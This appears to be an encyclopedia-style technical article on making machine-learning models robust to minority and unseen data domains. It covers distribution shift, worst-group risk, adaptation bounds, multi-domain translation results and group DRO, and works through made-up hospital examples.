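# Robustness to domains absent from training

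## Domains, minority domains and unseen domains

Domain robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to perform acceptably on every source of data that matters to its users, including sources that supplied little or none of its training data. It is part of the study of distribution shift, where the data a model is used on differ statistically from the data it was trained on. A common example is a tumor-detection model trained on scans from three hospitals and then used in a fourth, where the machines, patients and staff practices are different. The same problem arises when wildlife cameras are installed in new places, or when a text classifier is applied to an unfamiliar kind of writing.

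Researchers call each such source a domain, but they use the word loosely. In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that it has no clear and consistent definition in language research, where it can mean a topic, style, genre or medium. They formally define a domain as a joint probability distribution $P(X,Y)$ over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$, which determines which inputs occur, how often, and which labels go with them. Two hospitals are different domains if any of these differ between them, even if both produce chest X-rays.

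### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution factors as $P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$, the frequency of each input times the chance of each label given that input, or equally as $P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$. The standard names for shifts depend on which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation from input to label stays the same. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give the example of a model trained on younger patients and then applied to an older population. Label shift is a change in how common each label is, as when a disease is more frequent at one hospital than at another but patients who have it look the same at both. Concept shift changes $P(Y \mid X)$, as when a revised treatment protocol changes the outcome for patients with the same features. Butler and colleagues add a fourth kind, in which $P(X \mid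 Y)$ changes because different imaging equipment renders the same disease differently.

Butler and colleagues hold that in healthcare several parts of the distribution usually shift at once, and that the statistics alone may not reveal the cause. In their fictional example, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital. Reweighting the training data to resemble the new hospital's inputs barely helps, because the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which produces different readings for the same patient. The developers needed to calibrate the measurements instead.

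Usage of "domain shift" also varies. Piratla (2023), in *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild*, uses the term only for covariate shift, whereas Calderon and colleagues use it for any change in the joint distribution. The difference matters when interpreting benchmark results. According to *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025), the usual benchmarks for unseen domains mostly measure covariate shift and leave concept shift largely untested, so a good score on them is weak evidence of how a model will perform at a hospital where the same scan calls for a different label.

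### Average risk and worst-group risk

Training needs a number to minimize. A loss function $L$ assigns a penalty to each prediction, and the risk of a model $f$ is its expected loss over the distribution of interest. Nobody has the whole distribution, so ordinary training works with the $n$ examples at hand and minimizes their average loss:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i, f(x_i))$$

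This is empirical risk minimization (ERM), and its formula has no term for where an example came from. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal et al., 2021) gives the example of mammograms, where the hospital's identity is a "nuisance attribute" that the standard objective ignores.

In a made-up example, three of four hospitals supply 10,000 training scans in very unequal shares, and the developers then measure the model's error on new scans from each.

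| Hospital | Training scans | Share of training data | Error on new scans | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 90% | 5% | 4.5 points |
| B | 900 | 9% | 10% | 0.9 points |
| C | 100 | 1% | 40% | 0.4 points |
| D | 0 | 0% | unknown | none |

If new scans come from the hospitals in the same proportions as the training scans, the model's average error is 5.8%, but it misreads two in five scans from hospital C. Hospital C is a minority domain because it supplies only a small part of the training data. Hospital D is an unseen domain because it supplies no training data for the task, labeled or unlabeled, so the 5.8% average does not measure the model's error there.

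Ordinary training does so little for C because its objective counts only the average error. In 10,000 new scans the model makes 580 errors, of which 450 are at A and 40 at C. Removing 30 of C's errors would cut that hospital's error rate from 40% to 10%, while removing 30 of A's would cut its rate from 5% to about 4.7%, which hardly anyone there would notice. Either change lowers the average by 0.3 points, so the objective scores them as equal.

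*Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (2025) describes two ways ERM can produce such a gap. It can underfit features that are predictive in a small domain or overfit to incidental features of a large one. Suppose that technicians at A put a marker on the scans of their sickest patients. The marker predicts disease at A but not at C. Because the training data has 90 scans from A for every one from C, relying on the marker can still reduce the model's average training error.

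The alternative yardstick is worst-group risk. It divides the data into groups, computes the expected loss in each, and keeps the largest:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(f) = \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[L(y, f(x))\right]$$

Here $P_g$ is the distribution of group $g$. A group can be a domain, or it can combine a domain with a label, such as "healthy patients at hospital B". With error as the loss and hospitals as the groups, the worst-group loss in the example is 40%.

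*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that a model's error on its worst group is also its highest possible error on any future mixture of the known groups. The error on a mixture is a weighted average of the group errors, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and it equals the largest when the mixture contains only that group. In the hospital example, equal numbers of patients from A, B and C would raise the average error from 5.8% to 18.3%, and the error at a clinic that served only C's patients would be 40%. No mixture of the three can have a higher error, as long as each hospital stays as it was.

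That ceiling depends on an estimated error rate, and estimates from small domains are imprecise. If the developers had 100 test scans from C and counted 40 errors, the true error rate could plausibly lie between about 30% and 50%. Imbalances on this scale occur in practice. In CXRMultisite, a chest X-ray dataset that Yang and colleagues used, the largest group held 299,089 of the 338,134 training images and the smallest held 574.

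### New proportions and new domains

If the clinic begins to see more of hospital C's patients, the problem is subpopulation shift, in which every test domain was in the training data but the proportions have changed. If hospital D installs the model, the problem is domain generalization, in which the model must work on a domain absent from its training data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark built on this division, describes both training and test data as weighted mixtures of domains. In subpopulation shift, the test domains are a subset of the training domains with new weights, and researchers usually report the highest error over them. In domain generalization, the training and test data share no domains, and researchers usually report the average error on the new ones. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) illustrates domain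 generalization with a typical experiment, which trains on cartoons, sketches and paintings of dogs and tests on photographs of them.

Researchers disagree on how unseen domains relate to subpopulation shift. Wiles and colleagues treat an unseen domain as the limiting case of a rare one, where its share of the training data is zero. Yang and colleagues likewise count attributes missing from training as one type of subpopulation shift. Piratla instead calls subpopulation shift a special case of domain generalization in which the possible test domains are mixtures of the training domains.

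Moving from C to D matters a great deal in practice, although all of these are defensible as notation because the move only changes a weight from 0.01 to 0. Wiles and colleagues describe a common remedy for imbalance, which resamples each training example in proportion to its desired share divided by its actual share. Training as if the four hospitals were equally common would give C's scans a weight of 0.25 / 0.01, or 25. For D the weight would be 0.25 / 0, which is undefined, and there are no scans to apply it to. A hundred scans also give a rough estimate of the error at C, whereas D's error rate cannot be estimated until someone collects data there. The 40% ceiling covers D only if its distribution happens to be a mixture of the other three, which the training data cannot establish.

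*Contextures* (2025) instead separates subpopulation shift from domain generalization by the support of a distribution, meaning the set of inputs that can occur under it. It assumes covariate shift only. In subpopulation shift, every possible test input could also have occurred in training, while in domain generalization some could not. This test can disagree with the one based on names. A newly opened hospital with the same scanners and the same sort of patients as A is a new domain by name, but its scans may all be of kinds that the training data already cover. Conversely, a hospital named in the training data may later produce scans of kinds that the data do not cover.

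### A new scanner in a known hospital

If hospital A replaces its scanner, its images will look different even though its patients are the same, and by the definition through $P(X,Y)$ this is a new domain. Whether a model performs worse after the change has to be tested. In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained models on images from one manufacturer's scanners and tested them on another's. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

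Some of Guo and colleagues' datasets come from a single institution, so they closely match the case of hospital A. At a large Brazilian hospital, a model for detecting enlarged hearts scored 0.917 on the scanner make it was trained on and 0.801 on the other make. Training on the second make and testing on the first lowered the score much less, from 0.898 to 0.880. Throat-cancer CT scans from another single institution showed no loss in either direction. Guo and colleagues suggest that CT machines are more standardized than X-ray or MRI equipment. The results are noisy. Across ten runs, the two scores behind the larger Brazilian drop each had a standard deviation of 0.071. A hospital may well also send different patients to different machines, so the scanner is probably not the only thing that changed. Still, the hospital's name was clearly a poor guide to whether a scan resembled the model's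 training data.

*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) reports an experiment on blood-cell images using image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for a simple classifier. The experimenters removed the three directions in those numbers that best separated one scanner from another, retrained the classifier, and tested it across scanners again. The score rose by 0.145 for DINOv2-S, a general-purpose encoder, which suggests that the classifier had been relying partly on traces of the scanner. The gain was only 0.01 to 0.05 for DinoBloom, an encoder made for blood cells, so reliance on those traces cannot fully explain why classifiers do worse across scanners.

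Butler and colleagues mention that software updates can also shift the data enough to affect medical imaging systems. An update is harder to notice than a new machine because the records still list the same hospital and scanner model.

### A known genre in a new year

Concept shift, in which the correct label for the same input changes, can also happen over time within a familiar genre such as clinical notes. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, as Butler and colleagues recount, and doctors had recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. After the new code was introduced, the same description of a patient would have had a different correct label from the one a model had learned from past notes.

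Koh and colleagues account for time by defining each domain in their satellite-image dataset as a region in a given year. The test images come from the same regions as the training images but from later years, so the task combines domain generalization across years with subpopulation shift across regions. The training data includes images of Africa, for example, but none from the test years.

### Domains that divide in several ways

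People often disagree about which domain a text belongs to. In *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024) had three annotators label each of 9,124 English sentences by genre (11 options) and by topic (10 broad options or 100 finer ones). They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is unanimity. Kappa for genre was 0.53 on single sentences and 0.66 on five-sentence passages; for the finer topics it was about 0.4 in both cases. All three annotators labelled one sentence from a work of fiction, "Is that all that's left?", as conversation. Text collected from the web usually has no recorded genre, which makes it even harder to say which domains a model has seen.

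A combination of genre and topic can also be new when both are known. If a training set contains novels about sport and academic papers about politics, it may still lack academic papers about sport. Finer divisions almost always produce such gaps. Eleven genres and 100 topics make 1,100 combinations, so Barrett and colleagues' sentences would average about eight per combination, and they were not spread evenly.

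The hospital example shows that whether a scan counts as coming from an unseen domain can depend on how the data is divided into domains. Suppose hospitals A and B use scanners of make 1, while C and D use make 2. After training, A buys a scanner of make 3.

| How the data are divided | Scans from hospital D | Scans from A's new machine |
|---|---|---|
| By hospital | unseen | from the majority domain |
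| By scanner make | from a minority domain (100 training scans) | unseen |
| By hospital and make together | unseen | unseen |

The rows contain the same scans and differ only in how those scans are assigned to domains. That assignment determines whether the goal is to protect a minority domain or to generalize to a new one.

The worst-group error also changes when a group is split. Suppose that 300 of A's 9,000 scans, both in training and in later use, come from a portable device on which the model errs half the time. The other 8,700 then have an error rate of about 3.4%, and A as a whole still has 5%, but the portable device, at 50%, replaces hospital C, at 40%, as the worst group. Splitting a group can never lower the worst-group risk, because the group's risk is an average over its parts. If every scan is its own group, any model that makes a single mistake has a worst-group error of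 100%, which makes the measure useless.

Any subset of the data has its own joint distribution $P(X,Y)$, so defining domains by that distribution does not determine which subsets count as domains. Piratla advises choosing them based on the application. For a chest X-ray model meant for hospitals worldwide, he suggests that a domain could be patients of the same age or sex, or hospitals with the same location or scanning device. When deciding whether hospital D can install the model, it would help to ask what make of scanner it uses before counting it as unseen.

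## Adapting to a known target versus being robust across domains

Besides reporting its scanner make, Hospital D could send the developers a batch of old scans, or have its radiologists label a few hundred of them. The developers could then fit the model to D, which is called domain adaptation. Without any data from D, they can only train the model on A, B and C and hope it is robust enough to work at D.

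### What data each setting provides

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compare learning settings by the data available in training and testing. Their comparison has no row for test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts to unlabeled inputs that arrive after training. With that row added, and with adaptation divided by whether the target examples have labels, the main settings are these:

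| Setting | Data from the training domains | Data from the target domain | When the target data arrive | Where the model must work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitask learning | labeled | labeled, since every target is a training domain | during training | all the training domains |
| Unsupervised adaptation | labeled | unlabeled | before use | the target |
| Supervised adaptation | labeled | labeled, usually few | before use | the target |
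| Test-time adaptation | labeled | unlabeled | during use | the target |
| Domain generalization | labeled, from several domains | none | never | an unseen domain |

Multitask learning would serve hospitals A, B and C, which all supplied labeled scans. The other four rows describe methods for serving hospital D, and only the last method treats D as unseen throughout.

### Three objectives

Write $R_d(f)$ for the risk of model $f$ on domain $d$. The settings differ in which risks they try to keep low.

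| Objective | Quantity to minimize | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Risk on one target $T$ | $R_T(f)$ | adaptation |
| Worst risk over a set of domains $\mathcal{D}$ | $\max_{d \in \mathcal{D}} R_d(f)$ | protecting minority domains |
| Expected risk over a distribution of domains $Q$ | $\mathbb{E}_{d \sim Q}\left[R_d(f)\right]$ | domain generalization |

These can favor different models. Suppose the developers have three candidates with the following made-up error rates:

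| Model | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | Worst | Mean over hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 25% | 45% | 45% | 24.3% |
| 2 | 5% | 6% | 25% | 25% | 12% |
| 3 | 14% | 14% | 20% | 20% | 16% |

Hospital A would choose model 1 for itself. A regulator who cares about the worst-served hospital would choose model 3, and a company whose next customer is equally likely to be any of the three hospitals would choose model 2. The mean here gives each hospital equal weight, whereas ordinary training weights hospitals by their number of scans.

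Group DRO trains for the worst-case objective by minimizing the highest loss among groups in the training data, and D is not one of those groups. The expected risk is informative about D only if D comes from the same distribution of domains as the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that developers make this assumption when they tune a model by leaving out one training domain at a time and averaging the scores on the held-out domains.

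### A bound on the target error

If D sends unlabeled scans, the developers still can't measure the model's error there, but a theorem limits how large it can be. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a two-class problem with one source domain $S$, which supplies the labeled training data, and one target domain $T$. The developers choose a classifier $h$ from some class $\mathcal{H}$, such as all linear classifiers on a fixed set of features. If $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are its error rates on the two domains, then

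$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) \;+\; \lambda .$$

The middle term contains a divergence, a measure of how different the inputs of the two domains are. It considers every pair of classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ and looks for the pair whose rate of disagreement changes most between the domains:

$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) = 2 \sup_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \left| \Pr_{x \sim S}[h(x) \ne h'(x)] - \Pr_{x \sim T}[h(x) \ne h'(x)] \right| .$$

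The last term, $\lambda = \varepsilon_S(h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h^*)$, is the combined error of the best joint predictor $h^*$, the classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ with the lowest sum of errors on the two domains.

The proof compares $h$ with $h^*$. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree, so $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is at most $\varepsilon_T(h^*)$ plus the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on the target. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most $\tfrac{1}{2} d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$, by the definition of the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Adding these inequalities gives the bound.

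The terms need different data:

| Term | What it measures | Data needed to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon_S(h)$ | the model's error where it was trained | labeled source data |
| $\tfrac{1}{2} d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ | how differently the inputs are distributed | unlabeled data from both domains |
| $\lambda$ | how well any one classifier can serve both | labeled data from both domains |

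To estimate the divergence, Ben-David and colleagues label each source input 0 and each target input 1 and train a second classifier to tell them apart. This domain classifier has to come from the class of functions that mark where two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree. Finding the best one is usually intractable, so they approximate it. If the best one mislabels 45% of the scans from each domain, the divergence is $2(1 - 0.45 - 0.45) = 0.2$, which adds 10 percentage points to the bound. With a source error of 5.8% and a $\lambda$ of 4%, the target error is then at most 19.8%. If the domain classifier is never wrong, the middle term is 1 and the bound is useless, since no error rate exceeds 100%. The model may still do well on the target, because the difference between the scans may have nothing to do with disease.

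An estimate from a finite sample also needs a margin for sampling error. With $m$ unlabeled examples from each domain, the margin is

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $v$ is the VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}$, a measure of how flexible the class is, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. A linear classifier on nine features has a VC dimension of 10. For $\delta = 0.05$ and 1,000 scans from each hospital, the margin is about 1.6, so the bound is again useless. With 100,000 scans from each it is still about 0.2. The bound is therefore more useful for showing what transfer depends on than for forecasting D's error rate.

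Nobody can estimate the term $\lambda$ without target labels, and it cannot simply be assumed to be small. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, construct a case with inputs between 0 and 1. The source examples sit at odd multiples of a tiny step $\xi$, all with the label 0. The target examples sit at even multiples, all with the label 1. No input has two different labels, so this counts as covariate shift. The classifiers are thresholds, which label everything below some point 1 and everything above it 0. The divergence between the two domains, measured with these classifiers, is only $\xi$, and each domain has a threshold that classifies it without error. Yet the best threshold for the source is wrong on nearly the whole target, and $\lambda$ is $1 - \xi$.

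Unlabeled target data would not reveal the problem, because the target inputs would look the same if their labels were all 0. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee success without target labels by assuming only covariate shift and a small divergence. Assuming only covariate shift and a good joint predictor is not enough either if the divergence may be large. They also show that reweighting the source data to resemble the target inputs can greatly help on one task and badly hurt on another, even though the available data are the same for both.

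When a few labeled target examples are available, a model can be trained on a weighted sum of target and source error, $\alpha\,\varepsilon_T(h) + (1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon_S(h)$. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues show that this sum differs from the target error by at most $(1-\alpha)\left(\tfrac{1}{2} d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda\right)$, so a larger $\alpha$ reduces the effect of the mismatch between domains. But it also puts more weight on the small target sample, whose error rate is a noisy estimate. The best $\alpha$ depends on the divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ and on how much data each domain has.

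When the developers have no data from a domain at any stage, they can estimate only the first term. The inequality still holds for D, but reducing the error at A, B and C does not by itself limit the other two terms.

### The case for robustness, and the objections

The argument for training a robust model instead of adapting one rests on the claim that developers often don't know their targets, have too many of them, or see them change. A vendor of medical software can't list every hospital that will buy it, and a model fitted to one hospital's scanner may be out of date as soon as the hospital replaces that scanner. But many targets are known. A company that sells translation to other companies usually knows whose documents it is translating. Having many targets can also favor adaptation. Piratla argues that when the space of domains is extremely large, as in language, no one can train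 an accurate model that is robust to every shift, and that adapting a model where it performs poorly is the better strategy.

Even when the target is known, its data may not be available in time. Piratla gives the example of healthcare applications in which each patient is a domain, so developers would need data from every patient before deployment. Users may also lack labeled data, or the computing power to fine-tune a large model. These obstacles are smaller for unlabeled data. Piratla proposes a system in which each new domain registers a short "sketch", a summary of its unlabeled text, which the model receives along with each input. The model needs no retraining, and he reports that accuracy on new domains improves immediately. Missing labels are also a problem for the robust approach, because if hospital D cannot provide any labeled scans, nobody can check whether the robust model works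 there.

The remaining premise is that one model can serve everyone. The bound helps here because $\lambda$ measures what a single classifier must give up to cover two domains. If hospitals A and D follow different protocols, so that identical scans need different labels, then any model that doesn't take the hospital as an input must mislabel some scans at one or both. Piratla also worries that fewer features may be useful in every domain as the number of domains grows. A universally robust model may then be less accurate than one built for a narrower purpose.

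Machine translation offers some evidence on this tradeoff. The usual measure is BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. In *Domain Control for Neural Machine Translation*, Kobus, Crego and Senellart (2016) trained one English–French model on each of six domains and another on all six together. The pooled model did better on every domain, by 9.6 BLEU on literature, which had only 35,000 training sentences, and by 0.2 on parliamentary speech, which had 1.6 million.

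A model specialized for one domain can start from a general model. *Investigating the potential of Sparse Mixtures-of-Experts for multi-domain neural machine translation* (Chirkova, Nikoulina and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2021 benchmark by Pham, Crego and Yvon in which no existing multi-domain method could compete with training one model on all the data and then fine-tuning a copy for each domain.

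Chirkova and colleagues also measured how covering new domains affects performance on the named ones. A German–English model trained only on its named domains averaged 40.6 BLEU on those and 21.2 on unseen ones. When general web text made up half of the training mixture, the named-domain score fell by 0.3 to 40.3, while the unseen-domain score rose by 5.3 to 26.5. Mixing the two kinds of text in their natural proportions, where web text dominates, lowered the named-domain score by 2.3 with almost no further gain on unseen domains. A much wider network trained on the half-and-half mixture scored higher than the small model on both, at 41.9 and 26.9. A fair test of how much generality reduces named-domain performance would need an equally wide network trained on the named domains alone.

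### Measuring robustness and adaptability separately

A model can adapt well to a domain even if it translates that domain poorly before adaptation. *Improving Both Domain Robustness and Domain Adaptability in Machine Translation* (Lai, Libovický and Fraser, 2021) therefore measures robustness as a model's BLEU score without fine-tuning, and adaptability as its score after fine-tuning on a few hundred sentences from a domain. For English–German, the five domains seen in training included medicines documents, EU law and software manuals, and the five unseen ones included the Bible, TED talks and texts about COVID-19.

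Lai and colleagues compared ordinary training with meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly, and with their own method, RMLNMT. In RMLNMT, each domain seen in training has its own parameters for attention, the part of the network that relates words to each other. The model estimates how strongly each word belongs to each domain and blends the parameters accordingly, so it can treat "doctor" as a medical word in one sentence and an academic word in another. Meta-learning then starts from this blended model, with training examples sampled evenly across domains. They enlarged the ordinary models to match RMLNMT's number of parameters, so that RMLNMT would not have an advantage in size.

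Averaged over the five domains in each set, their English–German scores were:

| Training method | Seen, before tuning | Unseen, before tuning | Seen, after tuning | Unseen, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.3 | 21.4 | 31.4 | 21.8 |
| Plain meta-learning | 28.5 | 20.6 | 30.5 | 22.5 |
| RMLNMT | 37.1 | 21.9 | 37.2 | 23.4 |

Plain meta-learning was worse than ordinary training on both sets before tuning, but better on the unseen domains after tuning. This is because meta-learning of this kind takes a gradient step on a few examples from one domain and then adjusts the starting parameters to reduce only the loss measured after that step.

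A made-up model with a single parameter $\theta$ shows how large the effect can be. Its loss is $4.5(\theta - 1)^2$ on one domain and $0.5\,\theta^2$ on another. Ordinary training minimizes the sum, which gives $\theta = 0.9$ and a total loss of 0.45. Suppose the model can then take one gradient step of size 0.1 on whichever domain it meets. The step covers 90% of the distance to the best $\theta$ on the first domain, where the loss is steep, and only 10% on the second. Meta-learning therefore starts at $\theta = 0.1$, close to the second domain's optimum, and relies on the step to reduce the loss on the first. Its total loss is 3.65 before the step and 0.04 after it, whereas the ordinary model still has a loss of 0.33 after the step. Without data from the new domain, the model can't take the step, and the meta-learned model's total loss stays at 3.65.

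Lai and colleagues add that the improvement from tuning can make a weak model look better than it is. On documents from the European Central Bank, an unseen domain, tuning raised the plain meta-learning model's score by 1.32 BLEU and RMLNMT's by only 0.55, but RMLNMT scored higher both before and after. When they fine-tuned models on one domain and tested them on all the others, plain meta-learning scored on average 1.97 below the ordinary model, and RMLNMT 2.64 above it.

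Before tuning, RMLNMT beat ordinary training by 5.8 BLEU on the domains it had seen but by only 0.5 on unseen ones, and on the Bible it scored slightly worse (11.5 against 12.1). Tuning on a little target data raised its Bible score to 15.4. The English–Chinese results were more favorable. RMLNMT gained 4.6 on seen domains and 2.3 on unseen ones, and without tuning it beat the tuned meta-learning model on unseen domains by about 1 BLEU. Plain meta-learning also did better in Chinese, beating ordinary training on three of the four unseen domains even before tuning. How much robustness carries over to an unseen domain evidently depends on the domains and languages as well as on the method.

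### Adaptation with a worst case

Some methods use data from a known target but still prepare for a worst case. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, assume labeled data from several sources and a small unlabeled sample from the target. They estimate each source's rule for assigning labels, $\hat{P}^{(k)}_{Y \mid X}$, and define a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions that the target might have. In each of them the labels follow some mixture of the source rules,

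$$Q_{Y \mid X} = \sum_k \beta_k\, \hat{P}^{(k)}_{Y \mid X},$$

and the inputs lie close to the observed target inputs. Training then minimizes $\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_Q[L(y, f(x))]$, or in practice an upper bound on it that is easier to compute. There is only one target, so this is adaptation, but the worst case covers the developers' uncertainty about what that target is like.

Kim and colleagues saw their largest gains when target data were scarce. One task was to transfer from photographs of house numbers to handwritten digits, with ten unlabeled target images per digit. A model trained on the source alone scored 59.6%, the best existing adaptation method scored 66.8%, and the strongest version of their method scored 91.3%. They chose the settings for their method and the competing ones using ten labeled target images per digit. When they tuned their own method without target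 labels, it scored 85.1%.

All the experiments used a single real source, which Kim and colleagues resampled at random to simulate ten. This probably explains the method's weakest result, on the digit dataset Colored MNIST, where color predicts the label in the source but misleads in the target. The method scored 7.5%, against 73.1% for a group DRO model trained with labeled target data. The worst-case protection applies only if the real target is in the set $\mathcal{Q}$, but random samples from one source will tend to share its misleading correlation, and so will any mixture of them.

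### Models that need a domain tag

Another compromise is to train one model on all domains and label each input with its domain. Kobus and colleagues attached a domain tag to every word of a sentence, which improved on the untagged pooled model in all six domains, by 0.3 to 0.9 BLEU. An incorrect tag can lower the score by much more than a correct one raises it. Their information-technology test set scored 54.6 BLEU with the right tag and 10 to 14 points less with any other. Confusing news with parliamentary speech lowered the score by less than 1 point.

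A sentence from an unseen domain has no correct domain tag. TED talks were absent from training, so Kobus and colleagues used a classifier to tag each TED sentence with the closest of the six known domains. The model with these tags scored 19.55, compared with 19.25 for the model without tags. This works somewhat like test-time adaptation, since the unlabeled input determines how the model behaves.

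Chirkova and colleagues instead gave all unseen text a "generic" tag, which in training had marked only general web text. This worked poorly on unseen domains that resembled known ones. Their widest model scored 38.7 on medical subtitles without tags but 35.6 with the generic tag, because it had learned to translate other subtitles under a different tag. Their remedy, domain randomization, gives half of the training examples from each named domain the generic tag, so that the model also learns to translate those domains under that tag. The score on medical subtitles rose to 38.2, and performance on the named domains did not suffer.

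Over all six unseen domains, randomization raised this model's average from 29.9 to 30.4. The same network scored 30.4 without any tags, so randomization only reversed the loss the tags had caused. It also made wrong tags less harmful. Ordinary subtitles translated under the "law" tag scored 29.5 with randomization and 25.6 without.

### Examples in the prompt

A user can also adapt a large language model by placing a few labeled examples from the target in its prompt, the text it reads before answering. Piratla describes this as a way to avoid the cost of retraining, but cautions that researchers do not yet understand well when it works. The resulting score belongs with supervised adaptation rather than robustness because the model has received labeled target data, just as it would in fine-tuning, even though no parameters change. For the same reason, a score obtained with one of Piratla's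 sketches belongs with unsupervised adaptation. If hospital D puts ten of its own labeled reports in a prompt, the result is useful to D, but it is not evidence of how the model would do at a hospital that supplied none.

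## The worst-group objective and how it is trained

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) trains one model for hospitals A, B and C without assuming which of them will send the next patient. It belongs to a wider family of methods, distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which look for the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution in some set $\mathcal{Q}$:

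$$\min_{\theta}\; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\left[L(y, f_\theta(x))\right]$$

Researchers call $\mathcal{Q}$ the uncertainty set. It could contain every distribution within some statistical distance of the training data, but Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, warn that such a broad set can make a model too pessimistic, because training then optimizes for implausible distributions. They restrict the set to mixtures of $m$ groups that the developers name in advance:

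$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0,\; \sum_{g} q_g = 1 \Big\}$$

If $R_g(\theta)$ is the expected loss on group $g$, the loss on a mixture with weights $q_g$ is the weighted average $\sum_g q_g R_g(\theta)$, which is highest when all the weight is on the worst group. Suppose that partway through training the average losses are 0.2 at hospital A, 0.4 at B and 1.2 at C. An even mixture has a loss of 0.6, a mixture that is half C and a quarter each A and B has 0.75, and C alone has 1.2. Finding the highest loss over the infinitely many mixtures therefore only requires taking the largest of the three group losses, $\max_g R_g(\theta)$, which is the worst-group risk.

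### Earlier versions

In *Robust Optimization over Multiple Domains*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2018) arrive at this objective from a problem in cloud computing. A cloud company may maintain a single digit-recognition model for all its customers, who may send handwriting, house numbers or car plates. They look for parameters that give the smallest $\epsilon$ for which every domain's loss is at most $\epsilon$, which is the same as minimizing the worst domain's loss. They treat the problem as a game in which one player chooses the model's parameters to lower a weighted sum of the domain losses, and an adversary chooses the weights to raise it.

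Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, applied the idea to topics in text. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A language model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on other Yelp reviews. When they added news text until it made up 90% of the training data, the perplexity on reviews rose to 43, even though all the original reviews were still included. They therefore trained the model to minimize its loss on the worst mixture of topics. At each step, their algorithm ranks the topics by average past loss and gives the highest-ranked ones the maximum allowed weight. Sagawa and colleagues found this abrupt reweighting unstable under some settings, and their own algorithm adjusts the weights gradually.

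### The algorithm

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but the finished model does not receive one. A radiologist can use it without entering the hospital's name. Training starts with equal group weights, $q_g = 1/m$, and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a group and a training example from it, and compute the loss on that example.
2. Multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \times \text{loss})$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
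3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
4. Take a gradient step on the example, scaled by its group's weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla_\theta L$.

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a full-batch version, which updates all the groups at once from their average losses:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \exp(\eta_q R_g(\theta))}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'} \exp(\eta_q R_{g'}(\theta))}$$

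With the losses given above, equal starting weights and a step size of 1, one update looks like this:

| Hospital | Loss | Old weight | Old weight × exp(loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.407 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.333 | 0.497 | 0.25 |
| C | 1.2 | 0.333 | 1.107 | 0.55 |

The model's parameters then move against the gradient $0.20\,\nabla R_A + 0.25\,\nabla R_B + 0.55\,\nabla R_C$. Ordinary training would have weighted the three gradients 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 throughout, in proportion to the number of scans in each group. In group DRO, the number of scans has no direct effect on the weights.

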